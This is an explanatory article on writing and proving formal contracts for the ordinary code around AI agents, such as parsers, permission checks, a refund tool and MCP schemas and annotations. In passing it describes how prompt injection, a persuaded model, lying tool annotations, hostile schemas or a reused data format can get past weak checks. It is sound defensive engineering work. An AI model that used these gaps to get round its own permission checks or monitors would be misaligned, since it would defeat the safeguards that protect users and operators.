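# Formal contracts for the conventional code around AI models

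## The code around a model, and what a contract says

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act. The program sends text to the model, reads the reply and carries out the actions it specifies, such as making a payment or changing a file. Only the model is trained, and the rest is ordinary software, usually called the harness or scaffolding. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as all the code, configuration and execution logic other than the model.

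A formal contract states exactly what a piece of software requires before it runs and what it then guarantees. Since the late 1960s, computer scientists have developed ways to write such contracts and to prove that code meets them. Nobody can yet do this for a large model as a whole, but it is feasible for much of the scaffolding, the conventional code around the model that turns its text into actions.

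### One request through an agent

Take a shop whose support agent can refund orders. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The request then passes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Learned or ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User message | A person types any text at all | Neither |
| Agent loop | Code joins the message to standing instructions and earlier turns, and sends the whole to the model | Ordinary |
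| Model output | The model produces text, which may contain a tool call: a tool's name, an order number, an amount | Learned |
| Parser | Code finds the tool call and turns it into typed values, or reports an error | Ordinary |
| Permission check | Code compares the call with the rules and the current state | Ordinary, as a rule |
| Tool | Code moves the money | Ordinary |
| Result | Code turns the outcome into text for the model, and the loop starts again | Ordinary code, though strangers may have written some of the text |
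| Log | Code records the call and what came of it | Ordinary |

Coding agents, which edit and run software, have the same structure. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a loop that sends input to the model, parses its output for tool calls, runs the tools and returns the results until the task counts as complete. *Agentao* (2026) presents a runtime that other programs can embed, and makes the separation a design rule, so no action the model proposes runs directly. The runtime normalises the call, checks permissions, dispatches the call if it is approved, formats the result, and then redacts anything the model or the host program should not see.

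A sandbox usually surrounds all this. It is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a process can reach, but it does not replace the permission check. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), which divides the harness into eight components, points out that a perfectly isolated process can still carry out an unauthorised, destructive operation inside its own workspace. The sandbox and the permission check therefore need separate contracts. Each product also needs its own version of both, because the five harnesses compared in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) differ most in their permissions, confirmations and sandboxing. One of them, OpenCode, keeps permissions in the agent's logic and has no run-time sandbox.

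Some of the scaffolding around a model also relies on a learned model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, found that one of them, OpenHands, can have a language model judge each finished run and decide whether to stop or to prompt the agent again. A contract for that judge is as unattainable as one for the main model. Written rules, too, may be enforced by ordinary code or depend on a model's compliance. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), some agents may write only to declared places, and a short function rejects any file path that does not start with an allowed prefix, whatever the model outputs. Another agent, which has access to the command line, is told in its prompt not to touch the configuration of git, the version-control system, and this rule works only as far as the model follows it.

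### Why the ordinary parts allow exact statements

Part of the reason is that this code can be small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete agent loop of a research prototype, which is 18 lines long, including a cap on the number of iterations. Working products need more code because they add compression of long histories, subagents and several layers of safety checks. Even so, the parts that decide whether an action goes ahead are often short enough for one person to read in full.

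Ordinary code also has a defined meaning. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare called programming an exact science because we can, in principle, deduce from a program's text everything it will do in a given environment. Strictly, this is true of a neural network too, since running one is only arithmetic. But the arithmetic uses an enormous number of learned values, and none of them has a documented purpose that a proof could start from.

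The biggest difference between the model and the code around it is probably the task. Someone can fully specify "return a tool call if the text contains exactly one well-formed call, and otherwise return an error", but nobody has a formula over strings of text for "this complaint is genuine". Writing the task down helps even for tiny pieces of code. For example, a path check that compares raw text will accept `docs-private/keys.txt` when the allowed prefix is `docs` without a trailing slash. The bug is easy to see when you check the code against a contract stating that the file must be inside the directory `docs`.

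One objection to all this effort is economic. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* observes that money spent on a harness loses its value quickly, because scaffolding tends to shrink as models improve and developers now train models with particular harnesses in the loop. That seems right for prompt assembly and for managing the model's limited context. It is less convincing for tools and permission checks, because a shop's rules about money will last longer than any particular model.

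### Triples, loops and weakest preconditions

The basic notation is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, where C is a piece of code and P and Q are conditions on the state, meaning the values of everything P and Q refer to. The triple means that if the precondition P holds when C starts, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds at the end. Hoare originally wrote it as P {C} Q.

Suppose the scaffolding limits what an agent may spend on paid services. It keeps a fixed `budget`, the sum `spent` so far and the sum `left`, and each purchase runs two lines:

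```
left  := left − cost
spent := spent + cost
```

A reasonable contract is:

- P: 0 ≤ cost ≤ left, and spent + left = budget
- Q: left ≥ 0, and spent + left = budget

Suppose an agent has spent 30 of a budget of 100. A purchase for 20 takes `left` from 70 to 50 and `spent` from 30 to 50. The equation `spent + left = budget` is an invariant, a condition that every permitted step preserves. It holds before and after the purchase but not between the two lines, where the sum is 80. The whole purchase must therefore count as one step, and other code must not read the numbers partway through.

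This kind of reasoning goes back to *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967), which attaches a proposition to every arrow of a flowchart. For each box, one proves that if the proposition on the incoming arrow is true when control enters, the proposition on the outgoing arrow is true whenever control leaves. By induction on the number of steps, each proposition then holds whenever a run reaches its arrow. Floyd credited Perlis and Gorn with the underlying ideas. Two years later, Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text, with a rule for each construct of a small language.

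The rule for loops needs an invariant. If one pass through the body leaves P true whenever P and the loop's condition were true before it, then after the whole loop P is true and the condition is false. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with r for the remainder and q for the quotient, all of them non-negative whole numbers:

```
r := x; q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y; q := q + 1
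```

The invariant is x = r + y·q. For x = 7 and y = 2, the pair (r, q) takes the values (7, 0), (5, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3), and the equation holds each time. When the loop stops, r is also smaller than y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

Hoare's triple for this program has no precondition, so it covers y = 0, where the loop subtracts zero forever. The triple is still true because it expresses partial correctness, which constrains only runs that finish. Total correctness also requires the program to finish. Floyd had already given the standard way to prove this, which is to find a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever. In the division program, r is such a quantity if y > 0.

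An agent loop raises the same issue. "Call the model until it produces a valid tool call" is partially correct with the postcondition "there is a valid tool call", even if the model never produces one. With a cap on iterations, like the one in the 18-line loop, the number of attempts left falls on each pass, so the loop stops as long as each model call and each tool returns. The cap also weakens the postcondition to "there is either a valid tool call or an error".

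Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, reasoned backwards from the desired Q. The weakest precondition, written wp(C, Q), is the least that must be true at the start to guarantee that the code C terminates with Q true. For the division program, it is y > 0. For an assignment x := E, it is Q with every x replaced by E. For two statements in a row, the weakest precondition of the second becomes the Q for the first.

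For the purchase, start from Q, which is left ≥ 0 and spent + left = budget.

1. Going back over `spent := spent + cost`, replace `spent`: left ≥ 0 and (spent + cost) + left = budget.
2. Going back over `left := left − cost`, replace `left`: left − cost ≥ 0 and (spent + cost) + (left − cost) = budget.
3. Simplify: cost ≤ left and spent + left = budget.

Line 3 is the weakest precondition. A contract with precondition P is correct exactly when P implies line 3, so we can check the contract by proving one logical formula. Here P does imply line 3, because it already contains both parts. The calculation assumes exact whole numbers. Hoare noted that when a number grows too large, a real machine may never complete the operation, stay at the maximum, or wrap around. A proof that relies on one of these three behaviors holds only for machines that behave that way.

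### Design by contract, and a caller that may send anything

The word "contract" comes from Meyer, who compared a call from one piece of software to another with hiring a courier in Paris (*Applying "Design by Contract"*, 1992). The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kilograms, the courier doesn't have to deliver it. In software, the caller must satisfy the precondition, and the called routine must then satisfy the postcondition. A violated precondition is a bug in the caller, and a violated postcondition is a bug in the routine.

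Meyer therefore ruled that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an `if` inside the routine, never in both. The rule was aimed at defensive programming, the habit of checking everything everywhere. Meyer argued that redundant checks make software more complex, and that complexity is the greatest threat to reliability. A routine may be demanding, with a strong precondition, or tolerant, with a weak one. Based on experience with the Eiffel language, Meyer favoured demanding routines.

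This division of labour assumes that the caller is code someone can fix. When the caller is a language model, nobody can find and fix a faulty line. Its output depends on everything in its context, which may include a web page, an email or an order note where an attacker has planted instructions (prompt injection). Training can make bad calls rarer, but it can't guarantee that the next call will be correct.

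In the 2001 Eiffel tutorial, a contract governs the relation between two software modules, not between a module and a human or an external device. Bad user input calls for ordinary tests in the code. For this purpose, a model belongs with the users and devices, even if it runs inside the same system as the tool.

So the code has to test for itself whatever the model controls:

```
if 0 ≤ cost ≤ left then
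    left := left − cost; spent := spent + cost
else
    refuse, and change nothing
```

The precondition is now only that left ≥ 0 and spent + left = budget. Both conditions involve only state that ordinary code maintains, not `cost`. If nothing else can change these variables, every purchase and every refusal preserves both conditions. The parser has already rejected anything that is not a number, and Q still holds whatever number the model sends.

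Meyer's rule still holds after this change. The two lines that do the arithmetic can keep their demanding contract without a test of their own, because the `if` before them establishes what they require. Meyer describes the same pattern for two consecutive calls, where the postcondition of the first implies the precondition of the second.

The Eiffel tutorial recommends that developers usually turn off contract monitoring in the final version, or reduce it to preconditions, on the grounds that no contract ever fails in a correct system. But when the caller is a model, a failed condition on `cost` is an ordinary event even in a correct system. The test is therefore part of what the operation does, and it has to stay on.

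### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that code meets its specification; validation is checking that the specification expresses what people want. Hoare held that a program's most important property is whether it accomplishes its user's intentions, and offered proof as a way to establish this if someone can describe those intentions rigorously. In the purchase example, Q describes them incompletely. The weakest precondition came out as cost ≤ left, without 0 ≤ cost, so an engineer who copied it into the `if` would have a correctly proved program that accepts a cost of −50. An agent with 50 spent and 50 left would then have nothing spent and 100 left, and Q would still hold, because it doesn't rule out a purchase that increases the allowance. If Q also requires that `left` be no larger than it was at the start, the same substitution yields 0 ≤ cost ≤ left, but someone first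 has to notice that this requirement is missing.

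## Writing contracts for tools, message formats and model inputs

The shop's refund tool needs a longer contract than the spending counter, because it works on a table of orders that belong to different people. In order A17, the customer paid 80 euros for a kettle and some cups, and the shop has already refunded 30 euros for the cups. For each order, the shop stores `paid`, `refunded` and `owner`. It also keeps a `ledger`, a list with one entry per refund.

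### The contract for refund(order, amount)

In the contract below, `c` is the logged-in customer, and `old(x)` is the value of `x` before the call. Amounts are in whole euros, although a real shop would use whole cents.

```
refund(order, amount), in a session with customer c

requires  amount > 0
          refunded[order] + amount ≤ paid[order]
          owner[order] = c

ensures   refunded[order] = old(refunded[order]) + amount
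          ledger = old(ledger) plus one entry (order, amount)
          no other order changes
          paid[order] and owner[order] stay the same

on error  all orders and the ledger stay the same
```

Here are four calls, each starting from the state in which `paid` is 80 and `refunded` is 30:

| Call on A17 | Test | Outcome | `refunded` afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50, for its owner | 30 + 50 = 80, within the limit of 80 | Accepted | 80 |
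| 60, for its owner | 30 + 60 = 90, above 80 | Refused | 30 |
| −20, for its owner | The amount is not positive | Refused | 30 |
| 50, for another customer | `owner` differs from c | Refused | 30 |

As with the spending counter, the tool tests all three `requires` lines itself and returns an error if one fails. The only remaining precondition is that the stored data satisfy 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid for every order. An accepted refund preserves this invariant because the second line caps the new total and the first line rules out a decrease. Without the first line, the call for −20 would lower `refunded` to 10 and still satisfy the postcondition, just as the negative purchase did.

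A tool that answers every call with an error still satisfies the contract, because the `on error` line requires only that nothing change. We can rule this out by adding that the tool refuses a call only if at least one `requires` line is false, and that it reports breakdowns, such as a database outage, with a different error. These conditions are easy to leave out of a safety contract because refusing too many calls does no damage that a safety test would detect.

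### Frame conditions

The lines about what stays the same are the frame condition. They can look like padding, but they catch a common kind of bug. Suppose a programmer implements the refund with this database command:

```
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + 50
```

The programmer has forgotten to restrict the command to order A17. The command correctly raises `refunded` for A17 from 30 to 80, and the next line of code adds the right ledger entry. But the command also marks 50 euros as refunded on every other order in the shop, including B08, which had 200 euros paid and nothing refunded. A test that checks only A17 passes. The frame condition is the only part of the contract that this program is certain to violate.

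A list of everything that must stay the same would be long, since a shop also has prices, stock levels and addresses. The usual shorthand is to list what the operation may change and require everything else to stay the same. For this call, the list is `refunded[A17]`, the ledger and the log. The list includes the log even for refused calls, because the scaffolding should record those too. So "on an error, nothing changes" is slightly too strong taken literally, and a useful contract has to name the state it covers.

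The same default matters for whole agents. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes a rule that lets an agent reply to an email after reading it, unless the email came from a no-reply address. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies has obeyed the rule, because the rule does not forbid leaking passwords. One remedy the paper discusses is a restrictive default, which forbids every action the specification does not explicitly allow. This is much like a frame condition, but for actions instead of variables.

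The `on error` line also constrains how the tool makes its changes. If the tool increases `refunded` and then crashes before it writes the ledger entry, the customer's balance is wrong and the ledger has no record of why. The standard solution is a database transaction, which makes both changes or neither, but it covers only the shop's own tables. If an outside payment provider moves the money and its reply never arrives, the tool can't determine whether to report success or an error. That case needs a separate contract for time-outs and retries.

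### Where the customer's identity comes from

The third `requires` line gives little protection if the model fills in the argument `c`. The tool would then compare the order's owner with a name the model produced, and anyone who could persuade the model to use another customer's name would pass the check. Ordinary code has to set `c` from the login.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting applications to tools, contains similar advice. An application that runs a model acts as the client, which finds and calls tools on a server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, treats an identifier such as a shopping-basket number as a name that gives its holder no rights. Where clients log in, the server should check the caller's authorization on every call. Order numbers should be treated the same way. Clients can send their name and version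 with each request, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises against using this information for security decisions because the protocol doesn't verify it.

The ownership condition can also be written in temporal logic, which describes the sequence of events. Barke and Murali assign to it the rule that an agent may retrieve an order only after the corresponding customer has been authenticated. This version suits scaffolding that keeps an event log, but the same run can produce different logs depending on which events the designers record and when. Barke and Murali point out that two monitors reading such logs may disagree about whether the agent broke the rule. For the refund tool, comparing `owner[order]` with `c` at the moment of the call is simpler because it needs no history.

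### How much of this fits into a schema

Most tools come with something much weaker than the refund contract, namely a schema. The model's request usually arrives as JSON, a text format for structured data, and looks like `{"order": "A17", "amount": 50}`. JSON Schema is a language for describing which JSON values are acceptable. A schema for the refund tool might be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
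  "properties": {
    "order":  { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z][0-9]{2}$" },
    "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
  },
  "required": ["order", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`type` rules out an amount of `"fifty"`, and `minimum` rules out −20 and 0. `pattern` requires one capital letter followed by two digits. The last line rejects fields that the schema does not list. Without it, a call with an extra `"approved_by": "manager"` would be valid, and a carelessly written tool might read that field.

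The call for 60 is valid too. Nothing in the text of that call is wrong, and it breaks the contract only because the shop's database has 30 in one column and 80 in another. Line by line, the comparison looks like this:

| Clause of the contract | Can a schema express it? |
| --- | --- |
| The amount is a positive whole number | Yes |
| The order number has the right form | Yes |
| The order exists and belongs to c | No, this depends on stored state and on the login |
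| refunded + amount ≤ paid | No, this depends on stored state |
| The reply contains a number called `refunded` | Yes, in a schema for the output |
| `refunded` rises by exactly the amount | No, this compares two states |
| No other order changes | No, the other orders are in neither message |

Requiring the model to send `paid` and `refunded` along with the call would not help, because standard JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing one number in a message with the sum of two others. The figures would also come from the model instead of the shop. *Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) makes the more general point that schemas cover how to call a tool but not when the call is appropriate.

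### Constrained decoding

A schema can do more than reject bad calls after the fact, because it can also control how the model writes them. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token on the basis of these scores. Constrained decoding intervenes between the scores and the choice:

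1. The engine reads the output so far and works out which position in the grammar it has reached.
2. It builds a mask, which marks every token that could still lead to a valid output.
3. The model computes its scores as usual.
4. The engine removes the scores of all unmarked tokens, and the software picks from the rest.
5. The new token joins the output, and the cycle repeats until the software picks the end marker, which the mask allows only once the output is complete.

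Suppose the model has written `{"order": "A17", "amount": ` and the schema is the one above. The mask now blocks a minus sign, a quotation mark and a leading zero, however high the model scores them, and allows the digits 1 to 9. After a 6, it allows another digit or the closing brace, so the model can write 60 as well as 50.

The mask can also hide the fact that an order number is missing. If a customer never mentioned one, an unconstrained model might write `"unknown"`, which the parser would reject. Under the mask, once the model has started the call, it can only write a capital letter and two digits, so it produces an order number anyway. The call is well formed but probably about the wrong order, and only the ownership test protects other customers' money. It helps to give the model a valid alternative, such as a separate tool for asking the customer a question.

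How reliably do the engines enforce a schema? Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas from real software, including function calls, service interfaces and configuration files, and compared six engines: Guidance, Outlines, Llamacpp, XGrammar, and those of OpenAI and Gemini. They distinguished several senses in which an engine can cover a schema:

- Declared coverage means that the engine accepts the schema without an error.
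- Empirical coverage means that the outputs in the experiment complied with the schema.
- True coverage means that the engine allows exactly the outputs the schema allows.

The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. It estimates how reliable an engine is once it has accepted a schema.

The best engine supported about twice as many schemas as the worst. Guidance had the highest empirical coverage on six of the eight sets of schemas in the test, and Llamacpp led on the other two. The closed engines came last on all but one set, yet their compliance rates were very high. The model without any constraints had the lowest compliance rate. Geng and colleagues conclude that the closed engines' providers chose to implement only the features they could reliably support. For a safety check, rejecting a schema seems better than ignoring part of it, because a developer notices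 the rejection immediately but may not notice that an engine ignores `minimum` until a negative amount arrives.

The results date from January 2025, and the coverage tests used a very small model, so the ranking of products is probably out of date. The distinction between empirical and true coverage will stay relevant for longer. An engine that ignores `minimum` still counts as empirically covering the refund schema if the model never writes a negative number. An engine that wrongly blocks order numbers starting with Q also counts if the model writes a different valid number. Geng and colleagues note that true coverage is hard to measure without formal verification, because a schema can have infinitely many valid instances.

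Masking does not always slow generation. On the function-call schemas, the median time per token was 15.4 milliseconds without constraints and 6.4 with Guidance, which skips ahead where the schema allows only one continuation. Outlines took 30.3 milliseconds, after about 3.5 seconds of preparation per schema. Geng and colleagues also found that constraints improved accuracy on the underlying tasks by up to 4%, which is some evidence that forcing a format does not make the answers worse.

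However, whoever runs the refund tool can't rely on any of this, because masking happens where the model runs, and a call may come from a client that uses no constraints. MCP therefore requires servers to validate all tool inputs.

### What a server can declare under MCP

The current version of the specification is dated 2026-07-28, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one. A server describes each tool with a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, and may add an output schema and annotations about the tool's behavior. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), both schemas may now use the full JSON Schema 2020-12 language, including alternatives and conditions. The shop could thus require that the amount be at most 20 if the reason is `"goodwill"`.

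A refund limit that follows the balance has to stay in the tool, not the schema. Putting `"maximum": 50` in the schema would be correct for A17 at this moment, but wrong for most other orders, and wrong for A17 as soon as the next refund goes through. MCP also makes it impractical to keep rewriting the schema. The set of tools may change over time or depend on the caller's permissions, but it must not vary as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. Clients may also cache the list of tools, for five minutes in the specification's example. The schema can still include a fixed ceiling, such as 500 euros per call.

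The schema comes from the server, so an attacker could have written it. A schema may refer to another schema at a web address, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids clients and servers from fetching such addresses automatically. If validation fails because a reference is unresolved, the software should reject the schema rather than treat the missing part as permissive, which would let any value pass that part of the check. MCP also recommends limiting a schema's depth and the time spent validating it, since an attacker could write one that keeps the validator running indefinitely.

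If the server declares an output schema, its structured results must conform to it, and clients should check that they do. The refund tool's schema could require two whole numbers, `refunded` and `remaining`. After the call for 50, the correct reply has `refunded` at 80 and `remaining` at 0. A reply of 80 and 45 would also conform, and so would a correct reply from a tool that never wrote the ledger entry.

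A protocol error means that the request itself is wrong, for example because the tool does not exist. A tool execution error covers failures inside the tool, including invalid values and violations of business rules, and the client should pass it to the model so that the model can correct the call. The refusal of 60 is a tool execution error, and its text could be "At most 50 euros can still be refunded on this order". The model will probably then try 50, which is harmless because the contract allows it. But if the order belonged to someone else, the same text would reveal that customer's balance. The contract should therefore cover error messages too, and the simplest rule is to give the same reply for an order that does not exist and an order that belongs to another person.

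### Annotations are claims

MCP annotations come closest to describing what a tool does, as opposed to what its messages look like. There are four of them apart from a display title, and each is true or false. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains them and their default values:

| Annotation | Question | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | false |
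| `destructiveHint` | If it changes something, is the change destructive and not merely additive? | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | false |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside entities? | true |

The defaults are the most cautious values, so a tool without annotations counts as one that may destroy data. A client might run a read-only tool without asking the user and show a warning before running a destructive one.

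The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can set `readOnlyHint` to true and still delete files. The protocol doesn't check the annotation against the code, which the client usually can't see. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of MCP, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of Model Context Protocol's documentation for programmers, is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

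A tool's description can be false even when the server's maintainers are honest. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), a study of public server code, does not accuse maintainers of malice, because mismatches can also arise when the code changes and the documentation does not. Relying on an annotation therefore means trusting both that the maintainers are honest and that they updated it when they last changed the tool.

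Even an accurate annotation can mislead because its categories are coarse. A refund, for example, adds a ledger entry and deletes nothing. An honest developer could therefore follow the blog post's advice to set `destructiveHint` to false for additive operations, and a client that warns only about destructive tools would then pay out money without a warning.

`idempotentHint` has a similar weakness. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The refund is not idempotent, since two calls for 20 euros return 40. The second call might be an accidental repeat of the first, or the customer might have returned two cups at 20 euros each. To distinguish these cases, the call needs an identifier for the intended refund, which a true-or-false hint cannot carry.

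Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied such gaps systematically in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They first worked out what a tool's interface must provide if an agent is to avoid duplicated, missing or left-over effects, including a way to find out whether an effect occurred and a way to undo it. Then they examined 98,291 tools on reachable servers in the official MCP registry. Many of the tools carry annotations, but the annotations can't fully express any of these capabilities.

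Some of the missing properties depend on more than a single tool. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of commutativity, which means that two operations have the same effect in either order. With 50 euros left on A17, refunds of 20 and 30 euros commute, and both go through. Refunds of 40 and 30 euros don't, because whichever arrives first leaves too little for the other. Whether two refunds commute depends on both amounts and on the stored balance, so no fixed label on the refund tool can express it.

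The maintainers of MCP accept that annotations have limits, and their post advises anyone proposing a new one to ask whether it is a hint or a contract. If its usefulness depends on its being true, it belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. Annotations can still be one input to a policy engine, a program that checks each call against written rules. The shop owns the refund tool's server, so it can compare the contract with the code, but a client using a tool on a stranger's server can only restrict what the tool can reach.

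### Contracts for what goes into a model

The scaffolding also has an interface on the input side, where ordinary code prepares data for a learned model. Suppose the shop uses an image classifier to estimate whether a customer's photo shows a damaged product. The classifier takes a tensor, an array of numbers with a fixed number of dimensions. Here the tensor's shape is (1, 3, 224, 224), for one image with three color channels and 224 by 224 pixels.

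Suppose developers trained an image classifier on pixel values from 0 to 1. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and somebody forgets to divide by 255 before passing them to the classifier. The input has the right shape and every entry is a valid number, so the program raises no error. Take a unit in the first layer that multiplies a pixel by 0.2, subtracts 0.3 and passes on the result only if it is positive. For a pixel of 0.4, it computes 0.08 − 0.3 = −0.22 and passes on 0. Without the division, the same pixel is 102, so the unit computes 20.4 − 0.3 and passes on 20.1. Every later layer then receives numbers unlike those it received in training. The classifier still returns two probabilities that add up to 1, so its output looks normal.

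If a model expects pixel values from 0 to 1 and receives values from 0 to 255, a precondition that every value lies between 0 and 1 catches the mistake in almost every photo. A range check misses the reverse mistake, because values from 0 to 1 are also valid on the 0 to 255 scale, and the model receives a nearly black picture. Swapping the red and blue channels also goes unnoticed, since it changes neither the shape nor the range. It's better to prevent these mistakes by attaching the scale and channel order to the data and converting in a single place. Developers can also run a reference image through the whole pipeline and compare the scores with ones they recorded earlier.

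Units cause the same trouble in ordinary tools. If the model sends 50 to pay a customer 50 euros, but the tool counts in cents, the customer receives half a euro and the call still passes the schema check. Naming the field `amount_cents` is an easy precaution, though the model still has to follow it. Text can be misread in a similar way if software uses the wrong encoding, the rule that turns bytes into characters. In UTF-8, the letter é takes two bytes. Software that reads them as Latin-1, an older encoding with one byte per character, produces "Ã©" and reports no error, because both bytes are valid in Latin-1. Each family of models also has its own table of token numbers, and code that uses the wrong table may still produce numbers in the permitted range.

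These contracts differ from the refund contract in two ways. First, the caller is ordinary code, so Meyer's division of labor applies again. Second, the postcondition is weak, because it can guarantee two numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 but not that the kettle is broken.

*What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?* (2023) examined which conditions programmers get wrong when using machine-learning libraries, based on 413 informal specifications extracted from Stack Overflow posts about TensorFlow, Scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch. The most common needs were constraints on a single argument, such as its type or permitted values (the pixel range is an example), and constraints on the order of calls, such as training a model before using it for predictions. The sample probably understates silent errors like the one with the pixels, since people post a question only after noticing a problem.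 A companion paper, *Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (2023), added checkable contracts to Keras, including conditions on the training process that are not visible in the arguments of any one call.

*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) found that faults often arise at boundaries, for example between the result a tool returns and the host application code that parses it. Most of them concerned settings and configuration. The study recommends checking the response even after a successful call, and testing how a server behaves when a tool returns an empty, oversized or incomplete result.

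## Combining contracts when nothing is assumed about the model

The refund contract covers only one tool, but a refund also passes through the login, the parser, the database and a language model that has no contract. A guarantee about the whole system must combine the contracts of the ordinary parts and hold for any model output.

### Assumptions, guarantees and how they combine

An assume–guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A is a condition on everything outside a component and the guarantee G is a condition on what the component does. The component meets the contract if G holds in every run where A holds. Preconditions and postconditions apply to one call, while A and G can also cover an entire run, as in "the login service never mixes up two customers".

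Suppose component M₁ meets (A₁, G₁) and component M₂ meets (A₂, G₂). With ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies", the simplest composition rule is:

```
if    A₁ ∧ G₁ ⇒ A₂
then  M₁ and M₂ together meet (A₁, G₁ ∧ G₂)
```

If M₁ guarantees everything M₂ assumes, the pair assumes only what M₁ assumes. In the shop, M₁ is the parser and M₂ is the refund code. The parser's assumption is "true", which every text satisfies, and it guarantees either an error or a call with a whole-number amount and a well-formed order number. The refund code assumes exactly that about its input, so the two together assume nothing about the model's text.

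One component can replace another if it refines the other's contract. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A ⇒ A′ and A ∧ G′ ⇒ G, so the new component may assume less and guarantee more. A new refund tool that also refuses any amount above 500 euros refines the contract "`refunded` never exceeds `paid`", but not a contract that allows refusals only when a `requires` line is false. A faster version that leaves the test for negative amounts to its callers isn't a refinement either, even if every current caller does it.

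Contracts are harder to combine when two components rely on each other. Suppose a refund service and a bookkeeping service send each other the refunded total for order A17. Each service's contract guarantees that every total it sends is at most 80 if every total it receives is at most 80. Together, the contracts don't rule out a total above 80, because "p if q" and "q if p" imply neither p nor q. The services could pass the number 90 back and forth without breaking either contract, since neither contract's assumption would hold.

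The usual repair is to make each guarantee depend only on what happened earlier. The contracts then guarantee that the first total is at most 80, and that each later total is at most 80 if all earlier totals were. No total can be the first to exceed 80, so none does. This works only for conditions that a run violates at a definite moment. If two agents' contracts each guarantee that the agent will eventually answer if the other does, both agents can stay silent forever without violating them.

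### A proof for every sequence of model outputs

The same kind of induction gives the refund tool a guarantee that assumes nothing about the model. The refund wrapper runs the three `requires` tests and then makes or refuses the change. The invariant is 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid for every order. If it holds at the start, it still holds after the scaffolding has handled any number of model outputs, whatever they are.

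The case n = 0 is the premise. For the induction step, suppose that sₙ satisfies the invariant and the model then produces any text at all:

- If the text contains no well-formed refund call, the orders stay as they are.
- If it contains a call that fails a test, the wrapper refuses it, and the orders stay as they are.
- If the call passes, the two tests on the amount keep the order's new total between 0 and `paid`, and by the frame condition no other order changes.

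In every case sₙ₊₁ also satisfies the invariant, which completes the proof. For example, successive calls on A17 for 60, −20, 50 and 50 euros leave `refunded` at 30, 30, 80 and 80.

The proof assumes only that the model produces text. The result therefore holds even if an attacker controls the model, or if the model chooses each call after studying the wrapper's source code and all the wrapper's earlier replies. It still holds if the model is replaced with another. Together with the ownership test, the result limits the damage in a customer's session to the amount that customer has paid and not yet been refunded. Within that limit, the agent can still give refunds it shouldn't, such as one for a kettle that the customer broke on purpose.

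The induction step depends on the wrapper testing the accumulated total. If it tested only `amount ≤ paid`, the call for 60 would pass and raise `refunded` from 30 to 90. Barke and Murali describe the same failure in a shopping agent whose purchases each satisfy the tool's schema but together exceed the user's budget.

The proof depends mainly on two premises. The first is that all access to the order database goes through the wrapper. An agent with a command line and the database password could change `refunded` directly, and the proof doesn't cover that step. Other shop software may also write to the table, and each such operation needs its own case in the induction. For example, a price correction that lowers `paid` from 80 to 60 after the shop has refunded 70 breaks the invariant. The second premise is that calls do not interleave. If they did, two calls for 50 could both read a total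 of 30, and both would pass.

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) states premises of this kind. It proves safety for a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens moving between places represent the steps a system may take, and lists four assumptions under which the result carries over to the running system. One assumption fails if the agent calls a deployment service directly from a shell. Another fails if the net's starting state contains an approval that no human gave, which is like starting the refund proof from an order that already violates the invariant.

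A guarantee that rests on a model's accuracy weakens as calls accumulate, whereas the refund invariant is as certain after a million calls as after one. Suppose the shop uses a classifier to stop documents containing personal data from leaving its systems, and the classifier misses 1% of them. With 1,000 such documents and independent misses, the chance of no miss is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the expected number of misses is 10. For a 99% chance of no miss, the miss rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Assuming independence is optimistic if somebody is trying to get data out, because they can reuse a format that slipped through once.

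### The weakest assumption on a learned component

Sometimes a system depends on the model's accuracy no matter how the ordinary code around it is written. For example, a controller that steers an aircraft from camera images needs roughly correct readings of those images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, worked out how accurate those readings must be, without analysing the neural network.

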